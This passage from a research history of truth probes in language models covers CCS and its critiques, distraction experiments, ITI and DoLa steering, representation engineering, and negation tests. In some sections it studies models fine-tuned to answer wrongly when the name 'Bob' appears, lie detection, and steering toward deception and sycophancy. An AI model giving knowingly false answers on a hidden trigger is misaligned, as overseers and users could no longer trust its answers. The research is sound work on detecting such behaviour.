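Roger's remaining results are harder to answer. On test questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false. They still classified most questions correctly, because the averaged prediction can be right even when one of the two probabilities is badly wrong. The reply was that accuracy matters more than loss, and that an unsupervised method can include the test questions in its training data. That may be a fair defence of CCS as a classifier, but it gives up much of the original rationale that the probe finds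 truth because its probabilities are logically consistent.

On GPT-J, adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate at the last layer but did not affect the labelled probe. Reading the activations eight layers earlier reduced the problem. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token, and that the token after such a phrase has less to do with whether the answer was true.

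#### Contrast pairs

In May 2023, Emmons argued in a forum post that CCS performs well because of its contrast pairs, not its loss. The evidence came from the CCS paper itself, in which Burns and colleagues had also tested a simpler method with no consistency or confidence loss. This method takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). It averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS.

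EleutherAI later explained why the two methods get such similar results. Let *A* be the score that some direction gives the "Yes" text and *B* the score it gives the "No" text. Then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The top principal component is the direction that maximizes the left side. The right side tends to be large when each score varies widely and the two scores move in opposite ways. A high score for "Yes" then tends to go with a low score for "No", which is roughly what the consistency loss rewards, and wide variation plays a role similar to confidence.

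The simpler method still makes some use of the idea that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but it works without the special loss function. The new and useful part of CCS, for which it deserves credit, was building the pairs, normalising them and comparing the two halves.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant.

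To prove this, let *h*(*q*) be 1 if question *q* has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*). The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The averaged prediction is *h*(*q*). A probe that answers "yes" if a question contains the letter *k* and "no" otherwise would therefore have zero loss.

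Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ flips a probe's answer without changing its loss. Making this change wherever the answer differs from the one you want therefore produces a probe with the same loss and any answers you choose. The theorem requires a corrected version of the loss, because the original favours low probabilities for no good reason (in the table above, 0.4 and 0.4 have a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.6).

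Both theorems prove that suitable probes exist, but they don't show that CCS will learn an irrelevant property, because those probes may not be linear and training may not find them. Christiano and colleagues had made the same kind of argument about training with labels, where the direct translator and the human simulator have equal loss, so which one is learned depends on something other than the loss. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem remains without labels. As they point out in their forum post, Christiano and colleagues had considered checking a reporter for consistency in the ELK report, and warned that a bad reporter might learn to look consistent.

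#### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To find out what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy. Simpler methods based on the main direction of variation or on two clusters also separated the prompts by this word.

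This is puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so the word shouldn't distinguish them. In the comments on the forum post, one of the researchers suggested that the model has a direction for a combination of the two features. Suppose the activation along that direction is high when either the text ends in "Banana" or the stated answer is "positive", but not both. The activations would be as follows.

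| Last word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | low | high |
| Shed | high | low |

Each pair has one high and one low activation, which suits the CCS loss perfectly. The averages of the two columns are equal, so normalisation removes nothing. The last word alone determines which text has the high activation. The researcher had seen this pattern in plots left out of the paper. Another commenter, who had made many such plots of true and false statements, had never noticed it and thought it would be shocking if it held in general.

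The other experiments were less artificial:

- **A stated opinion.** Each prompt included a sentence saying that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that they may only have been detecting whether Alice's word matched the answer.
- **An implied opinion.** The prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies, while answering well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.
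- **An ordinary change of wording.** On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes became more accurate when the prompt asked for literal answers. Nobody had planted a distraction here, and it isn't clear how a researcher should choose the right wording without labels.

There is strong evidence that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, but weaker evidence that they find other people's beliefs. In one test of the second claim, Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset around the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance. They got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes, perhaps because Chinchilla was too weak or their code had a bug. They still thought the hypothesis was probably right, because representing what different groups believe would help a model predict human writing.

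They thought there was a 70% chance that unsupervised methods based on consistency would not directly help alignment, and a higher chance that CCS itself would not. One thing that would change their minds was an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the model's own knowledge. They thought Burns and colleagues had not shown this for CCS. Labelled probes worked well in all their experiments, but they didn't regard labels as a solution either, because nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows rather than what people think it knows.

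### Removing the distractions

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to repair CCS by changing the normalisation. They first average the two activations in each pair. Because every pair has one true text and one false one, the averages contain little information about which text was true, but they still contain information about the distracting word. A clustering algorithm can then sort the pairs into groups, such as a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. Normalising the positive and negative texts separately within each group removes the combined feature in the table above, since within the "Banana" group it is always low for one kind of text and high for the other.

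They tested this on Mistral-7B with film reviews and pairs of random words. CCS's accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77, and the top principal component's rose from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. The repair's success also gives some support to the explanation of the banana result, and Laurito and colleagues cite later work that found that models represent such combinations.

The method works only when a distraction divides the data into groups that a clustering algorithm can find. Laurito and colleagues say that it does not distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. They also failed to reproduce the result about Alice and companies on three other models, where ordinary CCS was already accurate. That result came from one of the Farquhar experiments that most resembled the human simulator, so the failure to reproduce it weakens the evidence that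 unsupervised probes confuse knowledge with simulated belief in practice.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

None of these experiments used a model known to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each fine-tuned model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob".

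Bob's errors follow a rule for each subject. In arithmetic, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so a model given "25 + 31 = 66" should answer "true" for Bob and "false" for Alice. In geography, Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it is in the eastern hemisphere.

In their main test, Mallen and colleagues trained each probe only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, then tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The harder questions represent one difficulty in ELK, that people cannot label some questions, and the switch from Alice to Bob represents the other, that nobody can trust the model's output. The researchers do have the answers to the hard questions, so they can check the probe.

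They report the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to follow Bob's wrong answers sets the floor, with an average AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on the correct answers for Alice sets the ceiling, at 0.87. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, so it closed (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or about three quarters, of the gap.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
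| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | – |
| Difference in means on single texts | 0.69 | – |
| Logistic regression on single texts | 0.68 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Training the labelled probes involved an ambiguity much like the one between the ELK report's two reporters. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either. When Mallen and colleagues moved probes from Alice's prompts to Bob's without making the questions harder, the best one recovered 89% of the gap. Probes in the middle layers had therefore mostly learned the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes learned the model's output and reproduced Bob's errors.

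CCS and the principal component need no labels, so they can train directly on the hard questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained them this way (last column), both methods got much worse, and the paper concluded that they "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". However, the two methods rarely learned to follow the model's output, whereas labelled probes needed a careful choice of layer to avoid doing so.

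Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that only flags cases where a model's activations look unusual, without giving answers of its own. The detector was fitted to Alice's easy questions and distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could be useful even when nobody knows the right answer.

The results depend partly on how the researchers made the models. On Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt format with a mixture of formats reduced the share CCS recovered from 0.67 to −0.01 but raised the share ordinary logistic regression recovered from 0.63 to 0.70. The models also differ greatly from a liar, because fine-tuning taught them a fixed rule tied to the name Bob, and they had no goal that depended on anyone believing their answers. The middle layers of a model that deceives people to achieve a goal might look different.

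#### VINC

EleutherAI used these models to test its own successor to CCS, called VINC-S. The method looks for the direction **w** of length one that maximises

**w**ᵀ(α*A*<sub>var</sub> + β*A*<sub>inv</sub> + γ*A*<sub>cons</sub> + σ*A*<sub>sup</sub>)**w**,

where each matrix *A* stands for something a truth direction might be expected to do. Scores should vary widely between statements, stay the same when somebody paraphrases a statement, move in opposite ways for a statement and its negation, and differ between examples labelled true and false. The four weights set how much each requirement counts. The best direction is the matrix's leading eigenvector, which a computer can calculate exactly, so the method avoids the variation between runs that troubled CCS.

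The extra requirements made little difference. Averaged over all layers with a standard prompt format, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 using only the labelled examples and 0.611 using only variance and negation. Paraphrases may have helped slightly. The negation requirement, which CCS was based on, made the results worse, and the best settings left it out.

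### What survived

The unsupervised method, CCS, has held up worst of the three things the ELK line might have contributed. It performed worse than labelled probes in the original paper, in Farquhar's distraction tests and on the quirky models, where training on hard questions was also supposed to give it an advantage. Its contrast pairs have held up better, and the most successful probe in Mallen's main test used them with ordinary labels.

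The problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what it simulates somebody else believing goes back to the human simulator of 2021, and Laurito and colleagues still listed it as unsolved in 2024. Labelled probes have not solved it either. Their success on the quirky models shows that a probe trained on labels from easy questions can sometimes identify the truth on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues had always allowed for this, but claimed that nothing guarantees it.

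The agenda's most practical contribution may be its tests, most of which came from critics of CCS. Farquhar's group and Mallen's both adopted Roger's random probes as a baseline. Laurito and colleagues reused Farquhar's distractions, and EleutherAI reused the quirky models. Hallucination researchers already tested probes on new topics, but this does not show whether a probe is following the truth or the model's output. Testing on the quirky models does, because their output on Bob's questions differs from the truth, and a lie detector has to work when that happens.

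## Interventions that make a model more truthful as it writes

A truth probe can suggest that a model represents the right answer while it writes a wrong one. Some researchers therefore changed the model's activations, hoping to make it write the right one. If they began this work independently of ELK, it is another separate origin of truth directions, besides hallucination detection.

### Editing activations before truth was the target

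Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to correct a language model's grammar. An English verb must agree with its subject, and other nouns between the two can mislead a model into choosing the wrong form. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. Probes on its activations predicted whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model went on to prefer the wrong verb, the probes already did worse at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. The researchers therefore intervened at that point:

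1. Stop the model after it has read the subject.
2. Have the probe estimate the probability *p* that the verb should be plural.
3. Compare *p* with the correct label *y* (1 for plural, 0 for singular) and change the activation **h** slightly to reduce the error.
4. Let the model read the rest of the sentence from the changed activation.

With the usual penalty for a probe *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), step 3 replaces **h** with

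**h** + η(*y* − *p*)**w**,

where η sets the size of the step (they used 0.5). If the verb should be singular and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.6, the activation moves by −0.3**w**. It moves along the probe's own direction, and further when the probe is more wrong.

The model scored the correct verb higher than the incorrect one in 78.1% of the test sentences before the change and 85.4% after it. On grammatical but nonsensical sentences, the figure rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests", and the change reversed that order. Its scores for the other words hardly changed. These results were good evidence that the model used the information the probe was reading.

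The method cannot correct a model on a question nobody has answered, because step 3 needs the right answer for each sentence. Later researchers avoided this by choosing the target in advance. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues introduced plug-and-play generation, in which a separate classifier nudges a model's activations towards a chosen topic or sentiment as the model writes. This is slow because it requires repeated forward and backward passes through the network. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that change a model's output when added to its activations.

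In their 2021 work on amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues instead removed the directions a probe had found and checked whether the model got worse at its task. To remove a direction **v** from an activation **h**, one subtracts the part of **h** that lies along it, (**h**·**v**/‖**v**‖²)**v**.

By 2022, researchers had pushed a model's activations along a direction and removed a direction from them, both for purposes unrelated to whether statements are true.

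### Inference-time intervention

For ITI, Li and colleagues took their examples of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in September 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, chosen because some people would answer them wrongly. For example, when asked what happens if you see a single magpie, Meta's LLaMA-7B answered that you will have good luck, while the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave Li and colleagues 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

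SAPLMA and CCS read a layer's whole activation. ITI works on attention heads, the parallel components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers. ITI has five steps.

1. Feed the model each question with one of its answers, and save every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the examples, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
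3. Select the *K* heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each selected head, find the direction θ from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones (the mass-mean direction), and the standard deviation σ of the outputs along it.
5. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every new token.

The changed layer computes

*x*<sub>*l*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*l*</sub> + Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *Q*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*h*</sup>(Att<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*h*</sup>(*P*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*h*</sup>*x*<sub>*l*</sub>) + ασ<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*h*</sup>θ<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*h*</sup>).

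Here *x*<sub>*l*</sub> is the activation entering layer *l*, and *P* converts it to the smaller vector that head *h* works with. Att brings in information from other tokens, and *Q* converts the result back. The last term is the intervention, and θ is zero for heads outside the selected set. If a head's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.2 along θ, setting α to 15 would add 3 units in that direction. The added term never changes, so a developer can build it into the model as one constant vector per layer, which adds almost no computation.

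Probes on many heads were no better than chance. The best probe, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate on held-out answers, and a single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%. Li and colleagues used 81 questions to choose how many heads to push (*K* = 48) and how strongly (α = 15). Pushing all the heads gave a best score of 35.4 on the test's main measure, compared with 42.3 for pushing only the selected heads.

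They also reported that a probe classified answers correctly 40 percentage points more often than the model wrote correct ones, and inferred that the model represents information it doesn't express in its answers. Part of this gap comes from the difference between the tasks, since a probe that guesses is still right about half the time.

### What changed in the answers

Two versions of GPT-3, fine-tuned as judges, classify each answer as true or not and as informative or not. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main score multiplies the two rates. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI doubled this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

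The loss of helpfulness was clearer for Vicuna, another model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its main score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84%. On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that as they increased α, the strength of the push, the model said "I have no comment" more often, and the main score rose and then fell.

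ITI had much less effect on which answer a model gave the highest probability. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version tests whether a true answer gets a higher probability than the false ones. Alpaca passed on 27.8% of the questions without ITI and 31.9% with it. One explanation is that ITI works partly by making the model's answers more cautious, which helps it avoid popular myths.

The sample answers in the paper's appendix fit this explanation. On 22 questions, mostly about superstitions, ITI corrected eight answers, often by making the model say that nothing happens, and made no correct answers wrong. On 17 questions about weather, it corrected five answers, made one correct answer wrong and left ten wrong. When asked where it never stops raining, the model named the rain forest without ITI and the desert with it. However, Li and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which categories improved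 most, so these samples are only suggestive.

They then tried the same directions, without adjustment, on three other sets of questions. Multiple-choice accuracy for LLaMA-7B rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The gains are small, but caution alone would not easily explain them, because the answer choices did not include "no comment".

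### Which direction to push in

Li and colleagues also compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at the best strength they found. The table's last column shows how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero means no change).

| Direction | α | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Change on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
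| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mass-mean | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

CCS improved the score by 2.9 points, the labelled probe's weights by 4.3, and the mass-mean direction by 11.8. CCS did worst even though the researchers used labels to build its pairs and to tell which end of its direction was "true". Pushing along a probe's weights amounts to one step of the kind used in the 2018 grammar correction. The mass-mean direction takes no training, only two averages and a subtraction. Li and colleagues recommend the version that uses this direction, in which the probes only select the heads.

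The difference between the average activations for true and false answers is a better direction to push along than the direction that best separates the two groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation consists of two numbers. True answers average 2 higher than false ones on the first number and 1 higher on the second. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, giving weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1. It relies mostly on the second number because that number is less noisy. A push along (0.5, 1) therefore mostly changes the second number, though true and false answers differ mostly in the first. A push along (2, 1) moves a false answer's activation towards where true answers usually lie.

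The mass-mean direction also disturbed ordinary text the most, which weakens the comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, corrected for this by comparing directions at strengths that disturb neutral text equally. They tested a range of directions between a probe like the one in the example and the mass-mean direction, on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mass-mean direction's effect on the model's preference for true answers. No direction in between was clearly better than mass-mean, which supports ITI's result in this test.

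Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call the ITI comparison the earliest sign of a split between the directions that detect a behaviour and those that steer it. The split may not hold for every behaviour. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found the same split for deception, but the reverse for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. For sycophancy, a labelled probe that learned which tokens to weight steered best. They suspect their data caused the reversal, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference.

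Their deception results also show a limit of such steering, which can change what a model says about deception without doing much to its own behaviour. When they pushed the model's activations towards deception while it read honest role-play conversations, it became more inclined to say that the assistant in them was being deceptive. The same push while it wrote replies made little difference to how deceptive another model rated them. However, the researchers averaged only 24 replies for each setting and did not check the ratings against human judgements.

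### Where ITI came from

ITI draws on the ELK line of work. Li and colleagues open with evidence, including CCS, that models sometimes "know" more than they "say". They use CCS as a baseline and thank Burns for discussions. They also cite Roger for the idea of training a second probe at right angles to the first, and this second probe still did better than chance. Their main criticism of CCS was that nobody knew whether its directions affected the model's answers or were only correlated with truth, and ITI was a way to find out.

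"Inference-Time Intervention" does not cite the ELK report, so its connection to ARC is indirect, through CCS. It also does not cite SAPLMA, which had come out two months earlier. CCS is only one of four sources it gives for the gap between what a model knows and what it says. The others are a 2021 study that extracted facts from language models, Kadavath's work on self-evaluation, and a study by Saunders and colleagues of models criticising their own answers. Kadavath's paper cites the ELK report, so these sources are not all independent of the ELK agenda.

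Four of ITI's five developers had worked on an earlier study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, first posted in October 2022, two months before CCS. They used probes to find the model's representation of the board and to guide changes to its activations, and the model's moves changed as a result. The ITI paper traces the general idea behind its method to plug-and-play generation, and credits probes to Alain and Bengio and other work on networks' internal representations. It doesn't cite Giulianelli's grammar correction or Elazar's amnesic probing, although both are closer to ITI in method than some of the work it does cite.

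The test, TruthfulQA, did not come from ELK either, since it predates the ELK report by three months. It still owes something to alignment research, because its co-author Evans works on AI alignment.

The ITI researchers were already editing activations for another purpose, which favours convergence, but they say that they followed CCS when they turned to truth, which favours crediting ELK. Strictly speaking, then, ITI is not an independent origin of truth probes. ELK deserves some credit for the problem, through CCS, but very little for the method, since the unsupervised direction was the weakest of the three that the researchers learned from data.

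It is harder to say whether ITI would have appeared anyway. The Othello study and TruthfulQA both came out before CCS, and Li and colleagues were also concerned about ordinary factual mistakes. LLaMA, which they chose for their experiments and may have needed, came out in February 2023, four months before ITI. These facts make a similar method likely but don't show that this team would have looked for truth in particular.

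### DoLa, which needs no truth direction

Three months after ITI, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) made models more truthful without looking for truth in their activations. It builds on the observation that factual knowledge tends to affect a model's predictions in its later layers. The method turns an earlier layer's activations into predictions for the next word, as if the model had stopped there, then compares these with the final predictions and favours words whose probability has grown.

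For each word the model writes, DoLa compares the last layer, *N*, with an earlier layer, *M*. It chooses *M* from a set of candidates by finding the layer whose predictions differ most from those of *N*. It then scores each possible next word by log *q*<sub>*N*</sub> − log *q*<sub>*M*</sub>, where *q* is the probability that a layer's activations give to the word. The following example uses invented probabilities to show how this could work for the capital of Washington State.

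| Next word | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| An irrelevant word | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 |

The model would ordinarily choose "Seattle". The irrelevant word has the largest ratio, so DoLa excludes every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the highest, here anything below 0.045. Of the remaining words, "Olympia", the right answer, has the highest score.

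DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's main TruthfulQA score from 26.9% to 40.8%, a gain of 13.9 points. Chuang and colleagues list 43.5% for ITI, but that figure comes from the ITI paper, where the unmodified model scored 30.5%, so ITI's gain was 13.0 points. The two gains are nearly equal, although DoLa used labelled questions only to choose among groups of layers.

On the larger LLaMA-33B, whether DoLa helped depends on the score used. DoLa lowered the share of true answers from 62.5% to 56.4% but raised the main score from 31.7% to 49.1%. It also cut the share of "I have no comment" responses from 38.1% to 8.2%.

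DoLa is better evidence than ITI that truthfulness interventions could arise without ELK. Chuang and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucination, so they adapted contrastive decoding, which compares a large model's predictions with a small one's. They cite ITI and TruthfulQA but neither CCS nor the ELK report. DoLa doesn't use a truth direction, though, so it doesn't show that hallucination researchers would have tried pushing activations along one.

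### Representation engineering

The following month, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) presented truth as one of many concepts that researchers can find in a model's activations and then change. The paper applied the same approach to emotion, power-seeking and fairness.

To find a truthfulness direction, they prompt the model with each statement, asking how truthful it is, and record the activation at the last token. They then take differences between pairs of activations and use the top principal component as the direction, much as Burns and colleagues did in their simpler alternative to CCS. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The method needs labels only to choose a layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

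To change the model's behaviour, one can add or subtract this direction, amplify the activation's existing component along it, or remove that component as in amnesic probing. Zou and colleagues got stronger effects by running each input with two opposing prompts and using the difference between the activations. This requires extra computation for every input, so they also trained small additional weights to produce a similar shift, which is a kind of fine-tuning. They report that increasing a model's honesty in these ways improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by up to 18.1 percentage points.

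Zou and colleagues also used the truthfulness direction to choose answers, without steering the model. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B was 29.9% accurate when they chose the answer it assigned the highest probability, and 65.9% to 69.8% accurate when they chose the answer whose activation lay furthest along the direction. They concluded that the low score was largely due to dishonesty, with the model knowingly giving answers that contradict its internal concept of truth. But simply asking the model to rate how truthful each answer was raised accuracy to 59.2%, a gain about three quarters as large. The model was hardly concealing the right answers if changing the question drew out so many of them. Azaria and Mitchell had also found raw probabilities a poor guide to truth, so a low score on this measure is weak evidence of lying.

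Zou and colleagues' review of earlier work covers every line of work in this history except the ELK report, naming Alain and Bengio, Belinkov, CCS, Azaria and Mitchell, ITI, the Othello study and amnesic probing. They also give a reason for avoiding labels that is close to ELK's: the absence of annotation bias is important "when trying to extract superhuman representations". By October 2023, a general method for steering models included part of the ELK problem, and its users could easily have learned about the problem without reading ARC's report.

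### Against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants truthful answers can also put examples in the prompt or train the model further. Li and colleagues compared ITI with both on LLaMA-7B, giving each method 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to learn from.

| Method | True and informative (%) | True (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 36.1 | 47.1 |
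| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Examples in the prompt, plus ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 |

ITI beat fine-tuning, mainly because the fine-tuned model gave more uninformative answers. ITI scored 6 points lower than putting examples in the prompt, which needs no access to the model's activations, and adding ITI to those examples raised the score by only about 2 points. Fine-tuning changed the model's output on ordinary text far less than ITI did, with a divergence of 0.01 against 0.40, probably because the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training.

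Most of the evidence since then compares steering methods with one another. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) combines a steering vector with a classifier, learns both from TruthfulQA, and reports better results than ITI on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a method from control engineering, which improved Llama-3-8B's main TruthfulQA score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of its answers informative. *IDEEA* (2026) adapts the steering to each input and still uses ITI, released three years earlier, as its main point of comparison.

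DoLa's benefits have been less consistent. *REAL* (2025) reports that DoLa raised multiple-choice accuracy from 28.5% to 33.7% on one model but lowered it from 35.4% to 34.3% on another.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare because TruthfulQA's creators have revised the test. *DISCO* (2025) describes how they corrected errors, dropped outdated questions and added a choice between the best true answer and the best false one. They now recommend this version, which has 791 questions, over the old multiple-choice format, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses it too. Guessing scores 50% on the new version, so a score of 50%, which would have been impressive in 2023, is now no better than chance.

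If a model represents right answers that it fails to write, steering should be able to bring out some of them. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and allowed models to answer "I don't know". For each question, they collected one standard answer and five random variations. They then steered the model along an "unknown" direction, which runs from questions it could answer to questions it could not.

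The intervention made models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when their wrong answers had been inconsistent. The increase was only 2 to 5 points when a model had kept repeating the same wrong answer. This fits the finding by Orgad's group that probes also had trouble with consistent mistakes.

Each model had answered some of the questions it got wrong correctly in at least one of the five variations, so it could produce the right answer. Steering corrected 11% of these wrong answers in Llama and 3% in both Qwen and Gemma. Random directions of comparable strength corrected 6% in Llama, 6% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, and a direction for "unknown" is not the same as one for truth. Still, the steering mostly improved when the models declined to answer, and Sadeghi and Becker interpret the few corrections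 as cases where the answers had been nearly tied, so that almost any push could have changed the result.

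## How the separate lines joined in research on truth directions

In June 2023, the same month Li and colleagues released ITI, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann posted the first version of *Still no lie detector for language models*. They ran similar tests on SAPLMA, a hallucination detector, and CCS, a method from the ELK line, using the same model. Azaria and Mitchell gave them the SAPLMA code and data, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power. In a forum summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they called lie detection "especially relevant for things like ELK". Most later research on truth directions has also drawn on several lines of work.

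### Probes that stumble over "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA for LLaMA-30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They read the activations at layers 52, 56 and 60, trained ten probes for each layer and held-out topic, and kept the most accurate of the ten. They then negated some of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They chose negation because formal models of belief require a person's attitudes to a claim and its negation to be consistent.

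The table gives accuracy in percent. About half the statements are true, so guessing scores 50.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, plain | Plain, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Science, negated | Plain, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, negated | Plain, all topics, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
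| Companies, plain | Plain, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | Plain, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated | Plain, all topics, plus negated science | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A probe unaffected by "not" would classify each negated statement the same way as the plain version. On the science statements at layer 52, its accuracy would be about 19%. The actual probe scored 37%, so the negation may have had some effect on its output, but it still misclassified most of the statements.

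More varied training data helped surprisingly little. Even probes trained on the plain version of every test statement, and on negated statements about the other topic, scored only between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences like those in their training data.

The CCS probes were trained on pairs, each made of a plain statement and its negation. They met the CCS objective almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At layer 56, they gave the plain statements an average probability of 0.99 and the negated ones 0.01, so they had learned to detect the word "not". This satisfies the CCS objective because the two probabilities are far apart and add up to one.

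The normalisation step in CCS should have prevented this by subtracting each group's average activation. It may have failed because these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units. After the subtraction, a linear probe has the same average score on plain and negated statements, so it can hardly put nearly all of one group above the threshold and nearly all of the other below, but a probe with a hidden layer can use other differences between the groups. The hidden layer may not be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings without more success. But when Bürger and colleagues later trained linear CCS probes on the same kind of pairs, using the newer LLaMA3-8B, the probes averaged 85% accuracy on new topics.

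### What a probe would have to show about belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also had conceptual objections, which better data or normalisation would not answer.

Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". For the rest, "true" nearly always coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe trained on these labels could pick up any of these properties, much as an ELK reporter could turn out to be a human simulator.

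Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. For any statement *x* and property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1.

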